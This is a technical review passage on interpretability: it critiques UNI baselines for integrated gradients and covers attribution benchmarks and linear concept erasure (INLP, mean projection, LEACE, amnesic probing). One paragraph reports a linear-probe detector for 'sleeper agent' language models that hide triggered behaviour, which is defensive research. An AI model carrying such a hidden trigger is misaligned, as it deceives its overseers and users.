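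The average correlation between UNI's scores and confidence ranged from 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the model. UNI had the highest average on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, and tied with AGI to two decimals on EfficientNet and Swin-Tiny. On ConvNeXt it came third with 0.16, behind Guided IG at 0.18 and AGI at 0.17. All of these correlations are weak, since even at 0.18 the scores account for only about 3% of the variation in confidence.

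Choi and colleagues say they report the absolute value of each correlation because attribution methods can produce strong correlations of either sign. But a negative correlation means that replacing the high-scoring pixels hurt the network less than replacing the low-scoring ones, so this rule counts a failure as a success. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures how often this happened. If the correlations followed a bell curve centred on zero, half of them would be negative, and the standard deviation of their absolute values would be about three quarters of the average. For UNI, that ratio is between 0.7 and 1.0 on all six networks, so the table is compatible with a method whose correlations are negative half the time.

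Deletion and insertion use the scores only to put the pixels in order. Deletion removes the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels, then the next tenth, and so on, and plots the network's confidence after each step. The result is the area under the curve (AUC). If confidence starts at 0.9, drops to 0.1 after the first step and is zero from then on, the area is 0.055. A low deletion score means that the method found pixels that the network can't do without. Insertion starts from an image without features and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is better. These are the averages over 10,000 images:

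| Network | Deletion: UNI | Deletion: IG | Deletion: AGI | Insertion: UNI | Insertion: IG | Insertion: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-v2-small | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
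| Swin-Tiny | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

UNI beat IG on every network in both tests. AGI had slightly better deletion scores than UNI on EfficientNet and ViT-B/16, and Guided IG tied with UNI on EfficientNet. UNI did best on insertion, where it came first on all six networks. The closest competitor was BlurIG on Swin-Tiny, with 0.63 against UNI's 0.68.

The insertion scores depend on the image the test starts from. Choi and colleagues call it "a featureless baseline" but don't specify it, and they use the same word for UNI's own baselines. A blank image would make the comparison fair. If each method instead started from its own baseline, UNI would begin with a nearly complete photograph, and restoring a few pixels might bring back the network's confidence.

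The plain gradient is missing from these tables. When UNI's search follows the gradient, its scores are roughly squared gradients, which rank pixels in the same order as the size of the gradient. Deletion and insertion use only that order, so ranking pixels by the size of the plain gradient should give similar results with one gradient calculation instead of 26.

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, reported insertion scores of 0.537 for the plain gradient and 0.294 for IG on Inception-v3, and 0.407 and 0.262 on ResNet-152. The UNI tests used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gradient alone may provide a good part of UNI's lead over IG.

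### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Deleting pixels may lower the network's confidence because it has lost its evidence or, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, just because the image is unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that very small deletion scores become less informative because deleting pixels can act as an attack on the network. UNI is particularly exposed to this problem because it gives its highest scores to pixels with large gradients, where a small change moves the output fastest.

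*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to test whether accuracy drops because the removed pixels were informative or because the network is unfamiliar with images that have pixels missing. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, unfamiliarity can no longer explain a drop. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each attribution method and each level of removal to average out random variation between runs. In a check on artificial data where the uninformative features were removed first, accuracy under ROAR held steady until 75% of the features were gone, when removal of the informative ones began.

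IG has done badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone when IG or guided backpropagation was used to select them. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), IG also failed to pick out the pixels that contributed most, even though it satisfies completeness.

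ROAR has problems of its own. The pruning study had to train 120 networks (8 methods, 5 levels and 3 runs), which ruled out ImageNet. Accuracy may also stay high until every copy of the same information is gone. ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that needed explaining, so *GANMEX* (2020) regards it as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. It also seems to favour smooth attribution maps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers' own method matched the leaders after they smoothed its scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

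Choi and colleagues mention ROAR but don't run it. A good result would have strengthened their case by showing that the pixels UNI highlights carry information a new network needs, but a bad one would have been harder to interpret, because UNI's pictures might be too sharp for the test.

### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker can sometimes change an explanation without changing the prediction. Choi and colleagues used an attack that could change each brightness value by up to 8/255, where 1/255 is the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The attack was designed to change the attribution scores as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. They used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full amount in the direction set by the sign of the gradient.

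After the attack, the rank correlation between UNI's old and new scores was 0.271 to 0.319, compared with 0.009 to 0.143 for IG and 0.012 to 0.139 for DeepLIFT. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, 35% to 41% stayed in the top 1,000 for UNI and 15% to 26% for IG. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%. UNI's explanations were therefore more robust than the others in this test, although the attack still replaced about three fifths of the most important pixels.

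At least one row of the results is probably wrong. The entries for ResNet-18 and Swin-Tiny are identical for all five methods in both tables. Two networks with such different designs would not match on all ten numbers by chance, so a copying error is likely. The tables therefore cover at most five networks, and a reader can't tell whether the repeated row belongs to ResNet-18 or Swin-Tiny.

AGI and Guided IG are also missing, although they were the strongest alternatives to UNI on several networks in the other tests. AGI would have been an especially useful comparison because it also finds its starting image by searching near the input.

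The strength of the attack is also uncertain. To change UNI's scores as efficiently as possible, an attacker has to differentiate through the unlearning step and all ten rounds of the search. For IG, the attacker only has to differentiate through a fixed sum of gradients. The paper doesn't explain how the attack handled this difference. If the attack ignored the search, it was weaker against UNI than against IG, and some of UNI's robustness would come from being harder to attack rather than from better explanations.

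### The language-model test

Choi and colleagues tested whether UNI brings the estimates from attribution patching closer to the exact results of activation patching. They measured the distance between the two sets of results on 100 prompts and three small language models. The distance was about twice as large with a random baseline as with a UNI baseline. It was 6.64 against 3.12 on Pythia-1B, 35.00 against 15.26 on GPT-2 Medium, and 10.17 against 5.25 on Llama-3.2-1B.

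A shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate. If a baseline lies closer to the original text, patching changes the output less, so the exact effects, the estimates and the gap between them all shrink. Suppose activation patching gives 16 and the estimate is 10. If a nearer baseline halves both, the gap falls from 6 to 3, but the estimate is still 37.5% too low. Dividing the gap by the size of the true effect would have avoided this problem.

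A random baseline is also easy to beat. Researchers who trace how language models work often use a second prompt, differing from the first in one respect, as the baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this when such pairs are available and otherwise uses a baseline of zero. Choi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and didn't tune UNI's settings for text. The results make UNI worth testing against those two baselines but give no reason yet to prefer it.

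### Missing features or a fooled network

Choi and colleagues write that unlearned baselines "can empirically erase or occlude salient features". The evidence is that confidence drops by 70% to 95% at the baseline. If they are right, the scores would divide up the difference between an image with and without its important features.

But they also measured how different the two images look with LPIPS, which compares a separate network's internal representations of each image. A score of 0 means no difference, and the average scores were between 0.001 and 0.025. Painting out a boat or a butterfly would normally produce a much higher score.

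Large drops in confidence from tiny changes to an image are characteristic of adversarial perturbations, which change the network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. UNI finds its baseline with a variant of a standard method for creating these perturbations, so the boat can still be in the picture even though the network no longer recognises it. The measurements fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the claim that the features are gone.

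The language-model test supports the same conclusion. When Choi and colleagues converted their baselines back into text by choosing the nearest word for each position, they recovered the original prompts. They call this unsurprising, which is fair given how short the search distance was. But if a prompt still contains all its words, it has not lost its features in any ordinary sense.

More direct tests would be easy to run. One could round the baseline to the brightness steps of an ordinary image file and see whether confidence recovers, which would suggest that the drop depended on changes too fine to be visible features. One could also show the baseline to a second network, whose confidence should fall too if the features were missing. The second test is imperfect because, as *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) observes, adversarial images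 made with one network can mislead others.

Choi and colleagues would reply that the baseline is deliberately close to the image, so that features fade gradually along the path. They also define a featureless baseline relative to one network, one task and one image, so a feature is absent once the network stops responding to it, even if a person can still see it.

This position is coherent, but it changes what the explanation means. UNI's scores then show which tiny changes would most quickly make the network less confident, not what the network would do if parts of the object were missing. Those scores may suit someone looking for weak points in a classifier, but a doctor who wants to know whether a network based its prediction on the tumour needs something else. The altered microscope picture that Sundararajan and colleagues describe would be a poor baseline for the same reason.

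### What the unlearning step adds

AGI explicitly uses adversarial images. Pan and colleagues argue that "absence of signal" is vague, whereas an adversarial image is clearly defined as the closest altered version of the input that the network assigns to some other chosen class. They also ask what distinguishes a picture the network called a koala from each of the alternatives, rather than why the network called it a koala.

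The method relies on the fact that the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. Their gradients must therefore add up to zero, which gives

$$\nabla F_c = -\sum_{k \neq c} \nabla F_k.$$

Whatever raises class $c$ lowers the other classes taken together. AGI picks one other class $k$ and changes the image in small steps that raise $F_k$, until the network's top answer is $k$ or the steps run out. Along the way it adds up

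$$A_i^{(k)} = -\int \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i}\; \frac{\partial F_k / \partial x_i}{\lVert \nabla F_k \rVert}\, ds,$$

where $s$ is the distance along this curved path. A pixel scores highly if the same change to it lowers $c$ and raises $k$. In practice the program uses only the sign of each component of $\nabla F_k$ to choose its steps, which helps it avoid getting stuck. It repeats the process for 20 randomly chosen classes and sums the results.

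In a photograph of a koala in a tree, the scores highlight only the animal when the comparison class is "toilet tissue". They also highlight the trunk when the class is "polecat", perhaps because polecats don't live in trees. Increasing the number of classes from one to twenty improved the insertion score on Inception-v3 from 0.408 to 0.561. AGI's deletion scores were worse than IG's on both networks in that study, for instance 0.048 compared with 0.032 on Inception-v3.

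UNI could work without its unlearning step, which only supplies a target, the list of probabilities that the baseline should produce. A simpler version could aim for equal probabilities for all classes, or just lower the probability of the predicted class, without changing the rest of the algorithm. With two classes, this should make almost no difference as long as the target is further away than $\varepsilon$, because the search moves down the gradient of $F_c$ in either case and the algorithm then sets the length of the change to $\varepsilon$. Since UNI fixes that distance in advance, it doesn't use the unlearned target to decide how far to move, where the target might have helped.

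With 1,000 classes, unlearning can influence the result by determining which other classes gain the lost probability. This might produce better baselines than a plain attack. Running both versions with the same distance, number of rounds and path would test this. Choi and colleagues don't report such an experiment or results for different sizes of unlearning step.

The nearest published test is a variant of AGI. Pan and colleagues kept their adversarial images but replaced the curved path with a straight line, as in IG and UNI, and the high scores became scattered instead of concentrating on the object. UNI's pictures look cleaner despite its straight path, but this doesn't clearly favour unlearning, because the images in AGI are much further from the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a single AGI step of 0.05 per value moves a 224-by-224 colour picture about 78 times as far as UNI's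 whole path. The comparison also relies on pictures alone, with no deletion or insertion scores.

UNI's lead over AGI in the insertion test may not come from unlearning, because the two methods also differ in distance, path and the number of classes they consider. No independent replication of UNI had turned up by October 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from its own paper. That evidence supports using a short path with a locally chosen baseline, but it doesn't yet support using unlearning to choose the baseline.

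### Other answers to the baseline problem

Recent work has continued to look for better baselines. Kamalov and colleagues start from an ordinary baseline $x'$ and average the IG scores over many others, all taken from the straight line between $x'$ and the input. If every position on the line is equally likely, this average reduces to one integral:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

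The only difference from IG is the factor $\alpha$, which gives less weight to gradients near the baseline. If those gradients contain random noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of its value under IG. Kamalov and colleagues confirmed this on three simple functions of three variables with added noise, but did not test the method on a trained network.

The smaller variance is less helpful than it sounds because the scores shrink too. For a linear function, the gradient is constant, so the factor $\alpha$ halves every score but reduces the standard deviation only to 58% of its former value. The noise is therefore about 15% larger relative to the score. The method does better if the useful gradients lie near the input and worse if the function saturates. For example, with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, IG from zero gives a score of 1, and the new formula gives 0.25. The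 scores now sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, instead of minus the output at the baseline. A pixel that matches $x'$ still scores zero, so a black baseline still biases the scores against dark pixels.

*GANMEX* uses a generative adversarial network, a model that produces realistic images, to make a version of the input that belongs to another class. For a zebra photograph, the baseline might show a horse in the same pose. This avoids the objection that the network has merely been fooled, since a person would also see the change. In a version of ROAR for pairs of classes, *GANMEX* baselines scored better than both a zero baseline and expected gradients. However, the method needs a second model, whose mistakes can end up in the explanation.

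*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects tests that remove features one by one and would instead judge a method by the error between its scores and the quantity they are supposed to explain. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but two methods can reach the correct total while dividing it among the pixels in very different ways, so a small error can't show which division is right.

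Sometimes the choice of baseline hardly matters. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) tried four baselines for a text classifier that detects expressions of agency, and they performed very similarly when the researchers removed or kept the highest-scoring words. In other language-model settings, a baseline far from the input can be a serious problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient method with a version that integrates from a baseline of zero, and found that integration made the attributions worse because part of the path lies outside the range of inputs the model normally receives. This result supports keeping the path short, as UNI does, but it equally supports using no path at all.

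*FlyHack* (2026) provides the clearest test of what a baseline affects. It studied a model of vision whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, replacing 604 connections one at a time to measure the true effect of each. It then compared these effects with gradient attributions for 20 combinations of model and behaviour. The attributions ranked the important connections highly with every baseline, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only when the baseline matched the replacement. Scores computed against zero, for example, could not predict the effect of substituting another value. If the same holds for pixels, UNI's scores may identify the right parts of an image, but their sizes won't show how much the model's confidence would fall if those parts were covered.

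## Erasing a property from a network's internal representations

IG and UNI score pixels, but a researcher may want to know whether a language model relies on the fact that a word is a noun. To test this, the researcher erases that property from the network's internal representations, keeps the weights fixed, and measures how the output changes.

### Why finding a property is not enough

Researchers usually look for a property with a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal representations of one layer. A probe for part of speech takes the numbers the layer produces for a word and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb, or another type. If it predicts well for new words, the layer contains information about part of speech.

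The network may not use the information that a probe finds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. A complex enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

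Control tasks check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. If a probe reaches 95% on part of speech and 90% on random labels, its success mostly reflects memorisation. But even a large difference shows only that the information is present in the representation, not that the network uses it.

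For some purposes, such as a safety filter, it is enough to detect that a network's representations contain certain information. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. A simple linear probe gave triggered inputs a higher score than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. An explanation also has to show what the network does with the information.

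As a remedy, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to erase the property from the representations, let the network continue from there, and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

### Three ways to erase a property

A representation made of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. One can erase a property by flattening this space along a direction $w$ in which the property varies:

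$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

After this projection, $\tilde h \cdot w = 0$ for every word, so a probe with weights $w$ gives all words the same score.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions given by the classifier's weights from the representations, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. A classifier for $k$ classes has $k$ weight vectors, so each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

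Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) do without the classifier in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. Their method, mean projection, averages the representations in each class and projects along the difference between the averages:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

If two classes have means $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the difference between the means is $(2, 0)$, so mean projection sets the first coordinate of every point to zero. Both means become $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate, whose average is the same in both classes, is unchanged.

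INLP can do more damage to the same data. The classifier it commonly uses, a support vector machine, depends mainly on the points near the boundary between the classes, so its weights might be $(3, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Removing the component along $(3, 1)$ moves the means to $(-0.1, 0.3)$ and $(-0.3, 0.9)$, which still differ. A second round removes the direction between them, which sends every point to the origin. This erases the second coordinate too, although the class means did not differ in it.

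In real data too, INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender in word vectors from linear classifiers, whereas Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed a single mean projection. Adding random projections after the mean projection reproduced the other effects of INLP, which suggests that INLP's later rounds remove more or less random directions. A weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme points can pull a class mean away from most of the class.

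Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, justified equal means as the target by proving that, for the usual (convex) losses, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean. To see that equal means are sufficient, note that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the classes share one mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving its output at that mean for every input.

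Many projections make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least on average. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the points. The matrix $W$ stretches the space until the data vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the stretching. LEACE then subtracts the result from $x$. Let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. With two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

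$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta.$$

Mean projection also moves every point along $\delta$, but by a different distance. Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ in one class and $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, -2)$ in the other. The class means differ only in the second coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which contains no information about the class but helps to predict the second. This reduces the average squared change to 1.

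The methods also differ in what they replace the property with, which is another case of the baseline problem. In the example with means $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, mean projection moves both means to $(0, 1)$, where the second class already was. A later layer may then treat every point as belonging to the second class. LEACE keeps the overall average, so if the classes are equally common, it moves both means to $(1, 1)$, halfway between their original positions. That midpoint seems more neutral, but the network may never have produced a representation there.

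### What linear erasure leaves behind

A property can be present without affecting the class means at all. Take four points and label each with the product of its coordinates:

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $1$ |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $1$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | $-1$ |
| $(-1, 1)$ | $-1$ |

Both classes have mean $(0, 0)$, so mean projection has no direction to remove and LEACE leaves the points where they are. INLP stops before its first projection because training a linear classifier with the usual losses produces only a constant guess, even though some lines classify three of the four points correctly. The property therefore survives all three methods, and a later layer can recover it by computing $|x + y|$, which is 2 for one class and 0 for the other.

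Even a linear output layer can use the information that remains. Suppose the label 1 stands for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the vocabulary has two nouns with logits $x + y$ and $-x - y$, and two verbs with logits $x - y$ and $y - x$. At each of the four points, a different word has the highest logit, and that word has the correct part of speech. So a model could keep choosing nouns and verbs correctly after a "perfect" linear erasure.

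Such remnants are large in practice. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. After mean projection, the non-linear network's accuracy was 81.6%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

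Projection can also leave a trace of the labels in the data used to fit it. Suppose a class has $n$ members and projection has moved its mean exactly to $m$. If we set aside one member $x$, the mean of the others is

$$m - \frac{x - m}{n - 1},$$

which lies on the opposite side of $m$ from $x$. A classifier that learns from the other points will therefore tend to get $x$ wrong, and errors that are this regular reveal the answer. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) reports that the original groups can often be reconstructed from projected data, even when the data contained no information about the property beforehand. Testing on words that played no part in fitting the projection avoids this particular problem.

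### The original experiment

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They used INLP to erase six linguistic properties from the output of its last layer, then passed the result to the matrix that scores each word in the vocabulary. The properties were a word's dependency label (its grammatical role, such as subject or object), its part of speech in 12 broad classes, its part of speech in 45 narrow classes, whether it belongs to a name and what kind of name, whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one.

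BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%. The table also shows the effect of removing the same number of random directions, and the KL divergence between the word probabilities before and after each removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy: erased | Word accuracy: random | KL: erased | KL: random |
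|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 8.53 | 8.11 |
| Narrow part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 7.63 | 4.61 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

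The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused, at least at this point in the network. A probe finds them far more often than guessing would, yet erasing them changes almost nothing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses them in earlier layers, and they found some effect when they hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries from layers 5 to 7.

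They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was only 0.085, but it uses raw accuracies, and a probe for named entities can reach 86% by always giving the most common label. Ranking the properties by how far each probe beats that kind of guess raises the correlation with the drop in word accuracy to 0.77. With only six properties, neither correlation is statistically significant. Erasure also removed far more directions for some properties than for others, which makes the drops hard to compare. The result for phrase boundaries is therefore better evidence against probes than the correlation is.

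Erasing the broad part of speech mostly hurt the model's predictions of function words, such as "and" and "the". With the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the erasure, the model predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb 3,982 times, up from 200.

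### The two controls

Elazar and colleagues also removed as many random directions as INLP had, to check whether the network was simply fragile. For the broad part of speech, random removal lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 32 for INLP. The evidence on dependency labels is much weaker, because INLP had removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing that many at random was nearly as harmful.

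A second control tests whether the damage came from losing the property itself or from losing other information along with it. The researchers attached the correct label to each erased representation as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for the broad part of speech and 92.7% for the narrow one, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had also removed information about words that knowing the grammatical role could not replace. Accuracy can exceed the original 94% because the labels and retraining added 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

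A full recovery doesn't prove that the erasure removed only the target property. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained output layer may learn to work around unrelated damage.

### The 2025 re-test

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with gentler erasers. They covered three of the six properties because the data for the others were no longer available. Each cell gives word accuracy after erasure, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions:

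| Method | Dependency label | Narrow part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.05% / 12.31% | 12.31% / 56.47% | 61.92% / 89.65% |
| INLP, repeated | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.60% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

Erasing dependency labels caused an 87-point drop in 2020, but the drop was only 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The KL divergence fell from 8.53 to 0.89 and 0.34, respectively. Both new methods removed only 41 directions, one for each class, and still lowered the probe's accuracy from about 76% to 14%, close to the 11% achieved by always guessing the most common label. Most of the original drop therefore came from damage to information other than the dependency labels.

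The controls also became clearer. Removing 41 random directions hardly affects BERT, so the remaining drop is easier to attribute to the property. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back, accuracy reached almost 97% for all three properties with either method, compared with only 87% for dependency labels and 92% for the narrow part of speech with INLP.

In the repeated INLP runs, random removal did more harm than erasure for two of the three properties, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link for those two. However, the comparison was unfair to INLP, which fails this test partly because the random control removed more dimensions. INLP's 779 directions for dependency labels overlapped, so erasing them removed only 629 independent dimensions, while 779 random directions would fill the entire space. The random control's accuracy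 of 4.67% matches what the original researchers recorded after erasing every dimension.

The same control is too lenient for mean projection and LEACE, because it removes as many directions but changes the representations less. For dependency labels, the average cosine similarity between old and new representations (1 if they point the same way) was 0.97 after random removal, 0.83 after mean projection and 0.92 after LEACE. Directions that separate grammatical classes account for more of the variation than random ones do, so removing them disturbs the network more, whatever they encode. As with unlearning, a stricter control would be to remove something unrelated that changes the representations by the same amount.

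The two parts of speech still appear to matter for word prediction, and the evidence on dependency labels has improved. The effects also remain when BERT cannot see the target word. In that setting, mean projection lowers accuracy from 57% to between 34% and 49%. Accuracy again fell most for determiners and conjunctions, although the conjunction scores were all multiples of 20%, which suggests a very small sample. The re-test doesn't cover phrase boundaries, but if removing 36 directions with INLP did no harm, a gentler eraser is unlikely to do much harm either.

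The original effect sizes don't hold up, and their order changes too, with narrow part of speech now having the largest effect instead of dependency labels. Even LEACE and mean projection differ by a factor of two on dependency labels. A researcher can therefore report how many points performance fell when a particular method erased a property, but can't treat that number as a measure of how much the network relies on the property. INLP nevertheless remains common. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning LEACE or mean projection.

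### Properties that occur together

A more precise eraser cannot separate properties that are correlated in the data. If 90% of names are nouns, compared with 20% of other words, erasing "is a name" may also remove information about whether a word is a noun.

A short calculation shows why. Let $m_1$ be the mean representation of nouns and $m_0$ that of all other words, and suppose an eraser has made names indistinguishable from other words on average within each of the two groups. Across the whole dataset, the mean for names still differs from the mean for other words by

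$$(0.9 - 0.2)(m_1 - m_0).$$

This is zero only if $m_1 = m_0$, which means the linear signal for nouns has vanished. An eraser can instead keep the noun signal and make the overall means equal, but then names remain detectable among nouns, among other words, or both. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two associated properties with two values each.

They also found this leak in practice. In chest X-rays, a tube often accompanies a collapsed lung. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet a classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The same leak remained in all four image networks they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a classifier may fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still recover it among nurses.

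Amnesic probing can err in either direction. Word accuracy may drop because the model lost information about nouns rather than names, or the model may continue to use names because they are still readable within each group. Grammatical roles and parts of speech overlap heavily, since subjects are usually nouns or pronouns, so the effects of erasing them may be partly the same.

He and colleagues propose erasing the property within each group separately. In the X-rays, this recovered most of the lost diagnostic accuracy without much more leakage than LEACE. Applied to names and nouns, it would measure how much names matter beyond the fact that most of them are nouns. However, the network could still guess fairly well which words are names from the noun signal alone. He and colleagues designed the method to protect shared medical data and didn't test it on word predictions.

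### How later layers respond

When researchers erase a property from an early layer, later layers can recover it. Elazar and colleagues erased the broad part of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, with the target word visible, and trained new probes on the layers that followed. The probes' accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points lower after erasure from a later layer. The layers that followed may have recovered the part of speech from non-linear remnants or computed it again from the surrounding words.

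This makes it hard to tell where a network uses a property. Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer experiment with LEACE, removing 17 dimensions where INLP had removed 360. Erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, as in the original experiment. In their own INLP run, the harm peaked at layer 6. They conclude that the causal effect is concentrated in layer 11. But the harm could also be greatest there because later layers have almost no chance to repair it. A small effect at layer 3 is therefore weak evidence that BERT doesn't use part of speech there.

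To keep later layers from restoring the erased information, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of larger language models. Each erasure changes the next layer's input, so they fitted LEACE one layer at a time, using representations already altered by the earlier erasures. For LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random directions.

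The Pythia result is suspiciously large. A predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each word or word piece would score 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should be able to do at least that well. Three of the four Pythia models did worse, so some of the damage probably came from giving their layers inputs unlike any in training. Random erasure doesn't control for this if it shifts the representations less.

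Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. They consider amnesic probing a suitable test, but warn that erasing a property may leave some information about it behind or affect other concepts, and that redundancy can hide the network's use of the property.

An alternative is to replace the property instead of erasing it. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, one with the property and one without, then replaces only the part of the second representation that the probe reads with the same part of the first. If the output shifts towards the property, the network uses what the probe found. The copied values come from a real input, so they are less likely to differ from what later layers normally receive, although their combination with the rest of the second representation may still be new. The researcher has to choose the layer and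 the word position in advance, and the result can depend on both.

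## Cutting out weights and neurons

Erasure leaves a network's weights unchanged, but a researcher can also delete some of them permanently, which helps to show whether two skills depend on the same parts of the network. For example, if deleting the parts that matter most for writing code barely affects the network's ordinary prose, the two skills are largely separate, whereas if the prose gets worse by as much as the code does, they share parts.

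Most of these experiments use transformer language models, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits after the last layer.

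### Pruning neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron $n$ by how active it is on the forget set compared with the retain set:

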